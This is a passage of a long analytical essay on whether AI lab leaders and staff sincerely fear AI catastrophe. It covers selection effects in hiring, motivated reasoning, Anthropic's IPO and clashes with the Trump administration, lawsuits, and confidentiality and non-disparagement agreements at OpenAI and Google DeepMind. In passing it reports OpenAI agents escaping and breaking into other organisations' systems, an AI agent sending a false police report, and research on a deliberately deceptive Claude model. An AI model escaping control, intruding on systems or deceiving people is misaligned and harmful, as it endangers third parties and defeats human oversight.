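Huang also points to insiders' behaviour, saying in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated* that people who believe AI will end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". Worried insiders usually reply that rivals would build the technology anyway and that they can make it safer from the inside, as Sam Altman and Neel Nanda have argued in different ways. This reply is coherent but also convenient, since staff at every lab can tell themselves that their company will handle AI better than whoever would replace it, and they can't all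 be right.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the labs, grants that the fear is sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts Jacob Coxon as a credible witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but sees little reason to trust their judgement outside their technical field. He argues that even if an AI were superintelligent and hostile, someone would still have to explain how it could kill everyone, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation.

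The usual reply to Marcus's objection is that a beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The analogy is reasonable for a loss of control, but less so for extinction, because killing billions of people spread across the planet is much harder than checkmating one king. In September 2026 Bill Gates warned that AI in the wrong hands could create viruses that kill hundreds of millions, according to Newsbeast's *Δεν είναι αλήθεια ότι η AI θα είναι το τέλος* (2026), but most of humanity would survive that. Marcus's objection is therefore much stronger against extinction than against a catastrophe.

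### Who joins and who leaves

A company's staff can become less worried on average without anyone changing their mind or hiding a view. An OpenAI researcher said in an online discussion that many people who fear extinction refuse to join the company, and that some who do join become very stressed, or feel sidelined, and leave. The researcher knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such fears, and called the circumstances complicated.

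In this account, most of those who remain treat the work as a job. They care about pay, family and pleasant colleagues, and have no strong beliefs about where the technology is going. The researcher doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones either.

This is one person's impression. By the same account, OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, so no single employee could have known most of the others well. The part about stress has some support. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm.

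Staff turnover and hiring can quickly reduce the share of a lab's employees who are worried about AI risk. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 50 of them worried. Each year, 30% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, but only one in five new hires is worried because many worried candidates turn the lab down. After one year, 39 employees are worried, and after three years, about 25 are.

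In the first year, 15 worried people and 5 others leave. The lab hires 20 replacements, 4 of them worried, which brings the number of worried staff to 50 − 15 + 4 = 39. The same rates for two more years give these results, rounded to whole people:

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| After year 1 | 39 | 61 |
| After year 2 | 31 | 69 |
| After year 3 | 25 | 75 |

The share of staff who are worried falls from half to a quarter in three years. Fewer warnings then come from this lab because worried staff have left, but an outsider might suspect that managers had silenced people.

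When a lab grows fast, hiring affects the share of worried employees more than departures do. If the same lab doubled in size every year, it would have 800 employees after three years. About 153 of them would be worried, three times as many as at the start but only 19% of the staff. Such a lab could produce more dissidents every year even as its typical employee became less concerned.

The rates in this example are invented, and no lab is known to publish real ones. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If the lab lost 10% of its worried staff and 30% of the others each year, and four in five new hires were worried, the worried share would rise to 75%. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and asks every candidate about its mission, may be closer to this case. The difference Coxon saw between the two companies could be largely the result of people choosing the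 one that suited their views.

In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun complains that the industry's labs poach the same engineers from each other and have become a monoculture, "hypnotized" by the belief that bigger LLMs lead to superintelligence. If he is right, labs attract people who overestimate AI's power, and some will overestimate its dangers too. Worry inside the labs would then be a poor guide to the real risk, as would calm at a lab that worried people avoid.

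### What people want to believe

Selection changes who works at a lab, but a job can also change what people believe. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence more leniently because it supports a conclusion they want to reach. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who do this still try to be rational, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable.

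On this view, an engineer with valuable shares in an AI lab can't simply decide that AI is safe. But she might scrutinize an argument that AI is dangerous until she finds a flaw, and accept a reassuring argument after one reading.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this kind of uneven scrutiny in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that no change meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The students who thought they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and more often repeated the test.

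An experiment involving money is closer to the situation of lab employees. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned people to argue for the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same documents and could earn a bonus by accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs still guessed considerably higher than the defendants. The gap was much smaller among people who learned their role only after reading the documents, which suggests that knowing their role affected how people read them.

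These experiments show that self-interest can bias honest people, but they don't measure how large that bias is at an AI lab, because none involved AI researchers or beliefs about extinction. Bias is also hard to distinguish from doubt based on experience. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that many studies of political reasoning fail to separate what people want to believe from what they already believed. A researcher who has watched many AI forecasts fail has good reason to doubt the next one, even if she owns shares in an AI company.

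People who work on AI safety can also have personal reasons to raise the alarm. They may like to think of themselves as saving the world, and their jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously. LeCun told students in Paris that the warnings partly serve to make those who give them look ethical, and spoke of "an enormous superiority complex", according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). LeCun has a motive too, because AMI Labs is betting on an alternative to LLMs, but neither his motive nor theirs refutes the arguments they make.

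### Telling disbelief from concealment

Someone who does not believe AI is dangerous can be expected to say much the same thing to every audience, and Jensen Huang mostly does. In 2023 he said he had never worried about AI. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem* reports that in January 2026 he complained on a podcast about end-of-the-world narratives that resembled science fiction. In October he told reporters in Berlin that talk of the end of civilisation was an invention.

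Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, concludes that Huang changed his position. Huang had declined to call AI fears a hoax when Donald Trump phoned him onstage at a conference, and had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He later told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can. But someone can advise companies to stop if they are out of control while believing that none of them are. Huang also repeated the advice in Berlin, saying that anyone who knows they are about to cause harm must stop immediately. His statements are consistent enough to suggest real disbelief, but they were all public, and a careful executive who was privately worried could have said the same things.

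Internal documents are a better test of private belief. Emails from OpenAI's early years revealed that Ilya Sutskever privately supported openness partly as a recruiting tool. No similar messages from Huang or LeCun about extinction appear to be public. A company's products can also provide a clue. According to Newsbeast, Nvidia recommends that its customers buy a new tool for confining AI agents that misbehave. The company evidently considers such agents a serious practical problem, which fits Huang's claim that better containment could have prevented the recent incidents but doesn't suggest that he secretly fears extinction.

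People who leave a company lose some of their reasons to protect it. Hinton spoke more freely about the danger after he left Google. LeCun kept calling extinction science fiction after he left Meta, so it is very unlikely that Meta had been making him hide a fear. AMI Labs gives him a new reason to criticise LLMs, but he dismissed extinction long before he founded it. Huang's departure from Nvidia does not provide a similar test. TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit* reports that he resigned in November 2026 over matters unrelated to AI risk and that the board reinstated him 11 days later.

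Insiders' personal investments are limited evidence of what they believe about AI risk. An executive who keeps AI shares may think the technology is safe, but someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to make its owners rich would keep them too, since the shares can only have value if people survive.

Ordinary retirement saving is also weak evidence of what someone believes about AI risk. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is a risk of about 1% a year, so it should affect a pension plan about as much as a one-percentage-point drop in expected returns. An employee could believe in that risk and still save almost as usual. Giving up money, as Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to do, is stronger evidence.

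## What a company loses and gains by warning about its own product

Executives who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may still avoid the subject because talking about it could hurt their company. Many critics of the labs think instead that warnings are good for business. Anthropic is the best company for testing both ideas because it has warned about AI more persistently than most of its rivals, quarrelled openly with the US government and then, in November 2026, sold shares to the public.

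### Investors and customers

Investors might pay less for a company whose leaders say its product could end humanity. After Anthropic's prospectus leaked in October, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* that attentive small investors had "every reason to question that path". He was more concerned with whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from growing than with extinction.

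Investors then paid more than Anthropic had first asked for. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November and settled on $83 eight days later. It also increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

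This doesn't prove that the warnings cost nothing. Anthropic had published its S-1 two weeks before it set the price range, so the range probably already included any discount for the risk of a catastrophe. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar promises, while people had been discussing a valuation of $2 trillion in early October. The warnings may explain some of that gap, but so may the weak market or the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure.

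Extinction would wipe out every investment, so investors have more reason to worry about a smaller disaster that leads a government to shut down Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's founders were also unusually free to say what they liked. The seven jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei promises that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". That promise is easier for him than for a chief executive whom shareholders could remove.

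Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or give up buying its products, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the company could easily afford to lose them. Losing private customers would be much worse, because two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and neither had a long-term contract.

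So far, little evidence suggests that customers have left. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone to ensure it complied. Its revenue in the following three months was still 47% higher than in the three months before. Some buyers may have stayed away, but spending by others more than made up for it.

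### Lawsuits

A warning can protect a company against some legal claims and weaken its defense against others. Shareholders who lose money will struggle to argue that Anthropic hid a danger it described in its S-1. But people harmed by its models could quote the same passage to show that the company knew of the danger and went ahead.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, then describes later incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

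The nonprofits also quote executives to argue that the companies knew what they were doing. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits cite Amodei's 25% estimate and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Altman said this before OpenAI existed, but a lawyer advising an executive today could still point to it as a reason to avoid memorable statements about extinction.

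*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits in the case also cite Anthropic's securities filings, in which the company states that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The nonprofits want the court to forbid all five companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current model, an order that could cost a frontier lab far more than any fine.

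No court had ruled on these arguments when the nonprofits filed their case, and the companies did not immediately respond to reporters. But the list of defendants suggests that silence offers limited protection, since the nonprofits sued Meta even though its leaders had mostly dismissed existential risk. Once several companies have publicly described a danger, it is hard for another company in the same business to claim that it did not know.

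### Staff and public opinion

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many job candidates a lab loses by warning about AI. Greg Brockman worried in 2015 about putting off the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire, and an OpenAI researcher has said that people who fear extinction often refuse to join. A frightening public statement could drive away both candidates who find it absurd and candidates who find it convincing. Anthropic has told investors about a less direct risk, that political hostility could affect visa decisions for its employees. This would matter to any lab that recruits abroad.

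Companies also worry about public hostility to AI. In September 2026, Axios described the labs as in "full panic" because they believed the public disliked AI and despised data centres. The panic predated Jacob Coxon's warning, which drew 142 million views on X. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, and he arranged a briefing for other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

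Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic told investors that increasingly organised opposition to new data centres could make it harder to obtain computing power. An executive who tells people that AI might kill them gives them another reason to oppose a data centre near their homes. It is probably not the main reason, since Axios found that power bills, lost jobs, deepfakes and the data centres themselves had driven most of the backlash until then.

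### Rivals, China and antitrust law

A company lets rivals catch up when it acts on its own warning by holding back a model, but not by issuing the warning alone. In a November essay, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that the two companies had been releasing models every four to six weeks earlier that year, so the pretraining delay was about as long as the usual gap between releases.

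A rough calculation shows how much this might cost. Anthropic's revenue had been growing by 47% in a quarter, or 13 weeks. If the delay pushed back all of that growth by six weeks, its revenue on any later date would be lower by:

1 − 1 / 1.47^(6/13) ≈ 0.16

That is a loss of about 16%, which would be very expensive for a company this size. The real loss is almost certainly smaller, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models and could still win new customers for them.

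Fear of losing ground to competitors in this way limits what the labs will do more than what they will say. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor took advantage of the pause. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September also depended on the whole industry taking part.

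Competition with China also makes it politically harder for a company to warn about AI. Donald Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. An American executive who calls for a slowdown can therefore expect people to question his patriotism as well as his judgement.

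Companies that slow down together to avoid losing ground may violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. OpenAI's representatives have told reporters that they talked with other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing development. No antitrust case over these talks appears to be public. Anthropic has warned investors about antitrust scrutiny, but the warning concerned its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

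*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Jordan Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI labs to share information about threats. The exemption might not protect an agreement to postpone a model.

Antitrust law is a good reason for a company to be careful about promising a joint pause, but it hardly justifies hiding its fears, since any company can legally say on its own that AI is dangerous. It can also ask the government to impose a slowdown on everyone, as Amodei did in November when he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

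### Anthropic and the Trump administration

Anthropic has suffered the clearest harm in Washington. In its S-1, it told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists what the company had in mind. Officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, treat it badly in government contracts or act against it in ways they would not act against a similar rival.

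Much of what Anthropic warned about in its S-1 had already happened, whereas lawyers often list unlikely dangers in these filings. Anthropic did not name Trump, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios' view that "the subtext is clear". The company also told investors it expected to keep speaking out and supporting political groups.

Anthropic's trouble with the White House began with lobbying. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. One of its advisers also opposed a deal to send American AI technology to Gulf states. White House staff resented this and Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, and they were annoyed by Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Most other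 technology executives were trying to win the administration's favour at the time.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture. He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. MEXC's *OpenAI selaras dengan Trump sementara Anthropic melawan regulasi* also reports that Sacks denied trying to harm Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for use across the government. He said he was only expressing a disagreement about policy, and that the company liked to present itself as the administration's enemy.

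Amodei responded with a long statement about how much he and Trump agreed on. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, he praised the president's AI plan, recalled a good conversation with him and mentioned a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. He withdrew no warnings and defended the company's support for a Californian safety law. But the statement shows that political pressure can affect what a company emphasises, even when it doesn't change the company's position.

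The later disputes hurt Anthropic more. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" because of its quarrel with the military. In August a district court found that the government's retaliation had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

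The June export restrictions followed the collapse of talks between Anthropic and the administration about AI risks. *"أنثروبيك" تحذر المستثمرين من استهداف إدارة ترامب لها* (2026), an account of Axios' reporting in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, adds that officials were repeatedly frustrated by what they saw as poor transparency and late reports of AI incidents. If they were right, the government had a reason to act that was unrelated to punishing the company for its opinions.

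Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe explain only part of this. The company provoked the Pentagon by refusing to allow certain uses of its models, and the Pentagon would probably have reacted the same way if Amodei had never mentioned extinction. Anthropic angered the White House in 2025 mostly by lobbying against a bill. The warnings made matters worse by giving Trump's allies an easy way to describe the company. They treat Amodei as a leading figure in "AI doomerism", a movement they consider obsessed with safety and far from the American mainstream.

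None of these disputes stopped Anthropic from growing. Albergotti called it a $60 billion company in May 2025, and 18 months later it sold shares at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, excluding stock options. It might have grown faster with allies in the White House, and a smaller company might not have survived a worldwide ban on its best products. An executive at another lab who watched this could sensibly have decided to keep quiet about AI risk while Trump was in office.

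Warning about its own product may now do a company less political harm. Democrats, who have called for more regulation of AI, won back control of Congress in November 2026, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*.

### The case that warnings pay

Many people think these costs are small next to what a company gains by frightening the public. They disagree about what the gain is.

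Some say warnings advertise the product. If a company says its AI might take over the world, a customer may conclude that the AI is capable enough for ordinary work such as accounting. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the latest encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group. The announcement was a legitimate warning that was also good publicity for Claude's skill at mathematics.

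Others think the warnings are for investors. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI might soon design its own successors, and both announced that they had filed confidentially to sell shares. Gary Marcus said their talk of a possible slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public that was turning against AI.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, made a more detailed version of this argument to the Associated Press in September. He thinks the big labs want to look like the safest bet to investors and to chipmakers and technology companies such as Nvidia and Google, whose deals give the labs computing power. Money and chips would then go to the labs that already lead, and smaller competitors would find it harder to grow. Rolfes called this "a wall or a moat" and predicted that the leading companies would cite safety as their reason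 for building it.

Warnings can also help with hiring. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders said they had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. A researcher who is frightened of AI and wants to work on the most advanced models would find such a company very attractive. Evan Hubinger was already working there, building a deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training could remove the deception.

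Sacks repeated his accusation about regulation after Amodei's November essay, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the labs. He argued that a big lab with one main family of models can absorb these fixed costs, but a company making many small custom models cannot. Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

The arithmetic partly supports Sacks's argument. If complying with a law cost every AI company $20 million a year, a lab with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend 50%. But lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic supported, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With that threshold, the startup would pay nothing, but a company just above it would pay 4% of its revenue, 80 times the large lab's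 share. Safety advocates reply that exempting small companies carries its own risk, because small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

Other critics worry about what the warnings leave out. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. The AP article also mentions hacking, surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres as subjects the companies would rather avoid. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, has likewise said that the real danger is not in the future.

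Daniel Kokotajlo fears extinction as much as anyone, but he thinks the companies' talk in September served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that Coxon had helped to create. He could be right even if the executives are sincerely afraid, because they might believe their warnings and still prefer rules they wrote themselves.

In brief replies to the Associated Press, Anthropic said that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had just paused training of its most advanced models.

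### Testing the two explanations

Garrison Lovely argued at the end of 2024 that if frightening people about AI were simply good for business, most large technology companies would do it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, and he found that Elon Musk was the only current head of one who explicitly said that AI threatened human existence. Jensen Huang dismissed the danger while Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders about the astounding benefits of AI and did not mention extinction. In Obsolete, Lovely concluded that if the labs ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, they no longer did.

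This argument is strong against the idea that fear sells AI in general, but weaker against the narrower idea that fear helps the few labs with the most powerful closed models, because companies sell different things. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and would lose from any slowdown. Meta spent years giving models away, and rules against releasing dangerous models would have hurt it most. A reader commenting under Lovely's essay similarly argues that companies' statements may follow their market strategies. On this view, we would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to warn and Nvidia and Meta to reassure, which is roughly what happened until 2026.

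Google's own leaders say far less about extreme risks than Google DeepMind's do. Google trains some of the best closed models and could afford to comply with any plausible regulation, so it should have as much to gain from warnings as OpenAI. The difference between the two groups of leaders looks more like one of personal conviction than of business interest.

Another way to test whether companies spread fear to win regulation is to look at their lobbying. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. A company that wanted regulation would have been expected to welcome the bill, or at least to try to improve it. Lovely thinks that most of the industry does not want regulation, and that executives began to sound more cheerful because they feared it.

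Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly support Senate Bill 53, and OpenAI reportedly used legal threats against some of the law's supporters. Sacks' theory therefore fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. Even in Anthropic's case, the law's exemption for smaller companies is evidence against the theory.

It is less clear whether the proposals of November 2026 would help or hurt the companies behind them. Amodei suggested that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would slow Anthropic down, but if every lab had to wait as long, the leaders would stay ahead. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with labs proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. A limit would give slower companies time to catch up, which a market leader would not normally want, but the richest labs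 could probably afford the best proof and cross first.

The timing gives the sceptics some support. In September the labs were asking for regulation from a president who had made clear he did not want it, so they risked little by asking. By the end of November, a Democratic Congress was coming and new rules had become more likely. A company that secretly hoped to avoid regulation would have had good reason to say less at that point, but the labs became more vocal. Still, a company that expected new rules whatever it did would also have wanted to help write them.

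The oldest warnings, which Shane Legg and Altman gave before their companies had anything to sell, are the hardest to explain as marketing. But they do little to explain why an executive repeats a warning in a particular month.

The sacrifices companies make are better evidence of what they believe now. Anthropic's six-week delay probably cost it a significant amount of money. Its refusal to give in to the Pentagon was a much bigger risk, but it showed opposition to surveillance and autonomous weapons, which people can oppose without fearing extinction. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so it also had ordinary legal reasons to stop.

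Both companies have avoided larger sacrifices. When Anthropic revised its safety guidelines in February 2026, it separated what it would avoid even if other companies did not from what it thought the whole industry should avoid, and it would not commit to the latter alone. This arrangement would suit an executive who did not fear extinction, but one who did might also accept it, reasoning that a lab that stopped by itself would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

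The theories make different predictions, and the record only partly matches any of them:

| | If the fear is sincere | If it is marketing | If it is regulatory capture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Leaders who feared AI early on | Any company selling AI | Labs that can afford strict rules | Mostly the frontier labs, with Google's own leaders quieter |
| When | As AI becomes more capable | When raising money | When lawmakers might act | Altman grew calmer from 2023 to 2025, then alarmed in 2026 |
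| Lobbying | For strict rules | For few rules | For rules that burden small rivals | OpenAI fought SB 1047, and Anthropic backed SB 53, which exempts small companies |
| Sacrifices | Some, even alone | Only for show | Only if rivals share them | Short delays alone, and longer pauses only if others join |

Altman's record is hard to explain by fear or fundraising alone. He did not become more alarmed as OpenAI's models improved, as one would expect if he was simply afraid. Nor did he keep warning while the company's value climbed to about $500 billion in 2025, as one would expect if he was using fear to raise money. The best explanation for those years is probably that he believed in the danger less, or had more to lose by mentioning it.

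Anthropic's record on state laws is just as hard to explain by regulatory capture or sincere fear alone. In 2025 it angered the White House by fighting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Sincere fear can explain that fight, but a company interested only in its profits would have had little reason to take it on. A year later, Anthropic's own draft federal bill would have cancelled most of the main state laws and made it very difficult to stop a dangerous model, which regulatory capture can explain more easily than sincere fear can. A company whose leaders worry about AI but trust themselves more than they trust regulators might do both.

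## What an employee risks by speaking

An employee who speaks alone about AI risk can lose her job, her shares and her prospects in the field, whereas the consequences of a company's warning are shared among its investors, customers and staff. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told TIME that giving the interview might cost him vested equity worth millions of dollars. He gave it anyway because he thought a public discussion of what was happening at AI companies was more important.

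### How the restraints work

Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to disclose company information, and non-disparagement clauses forbid them to criticise the company. A researcher who publishes the results of an internal safety test probably breaks a confidentiality agreement, even if the results are flattering. If she writes that her former employer is reckless, she breaks a non-disparagement clause without revealing any secret.

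A worker bound by confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can still say that AI in general might kill everyone. But if someone asks how she knows, a good answer could breach those agreements, because it would describe what she saw at work or what she thinks of the people in charge. Contracts like these make public warnings vaguer and therefore easier to dismiss.

Equity makes losing a job more expensive. Labs pay researchers partly in shares, or in rights that work like shares, which usually vest (become the employee's property) over several years. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of equity that vests evenly over four years. If she resigns or loses her job after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and forfeits $2.5 million. At that point she risks the $2.5 million by saying anything that could get her fired, even if the company has no rule about speech.

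A company can even attach conditions to shares that have already vested, or control who may sell them. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so a former employee whom the company excludes from its approved sales could own shares worth millions and be unable to sell them.

Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. A worker who suspects retaliation has to show what the real reason was, and the employer holds most of the evidence. A dismissed worker on a work visa may also have to leave the country.

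Damage to a career is the hardest of these risks to measure, because a lab that turns down an outspoken candidate is unlikely to tell her why. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a bad reputation with two or three of them closes off much of the field. Some people have recovered well. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and he went on to found an investment fund. But people know his story because he succeeded, and a less prominent engineer cannot count on doing as well.

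### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused believed they would lose equity they had already earned. Saunders signed to keep the right to sell his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and left in April, refused to sign. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he said he had given up his equity so he could criticise the company.

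The agreement was powerful because OpenAI's employees had to decide whether to sign it as they were leaving, when refusing meant losing pay they had already earned. For Kokotajlo, that was nearly $2 million. People usually negotiate terms before they start a job, when they can still take another one.

After Vox published a story on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back equity from former employees who criticised it, and told Saunders it did not intend to enforce his agreement. He still regarded his interview as a gamble. He had signed a contract, and his protection was a statement of intent from the company he was about to criticise. He and Kokotajlo also told TIME that confidentiality agreements at the leading labs were so broad that speaking publicly would be risky even without the non-disparagement terms.

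The exit agreements make it harder to know what people who left quietly believed. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, gave no reasons for leaving. A former employee who said nothing might have been satisfied with the company, or might have been worried but had signed an exit agreement.

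On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali et al.). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

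The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, support a culture of open criticism, and create a process for employees to raise concerns with board members, regulators and independent watchdogs. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who went public, but only if those employees had first tried that process without success.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, said anyone hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed. The only specific complaint it could find from Kokotajlo in the New York Times' coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine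 without proper testing. Microsoft denied the claim.

Platformer accepted that the contracts might explain the lack of detail, but people who had nothing more to reveal could have offered the same explanation. This uncertainty hurts workers with serious evidence most, because they are hard to tell apart from workers who have none.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit that month over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024.

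IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch complained the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and has no exemption for protected disclosures. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation, whatever the contract says. Kirsch said he raised the problem through a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

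Other British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". Two employees spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. According to NDTV, one told the Post that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about actual and potential harms from AI.

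A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company does not use the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the part that applies after employment from its terms for new hires. New hires are still barred from disparaging Google while they work there. The company did not say whether it would amend existing contracts. It also said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and that staff could take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

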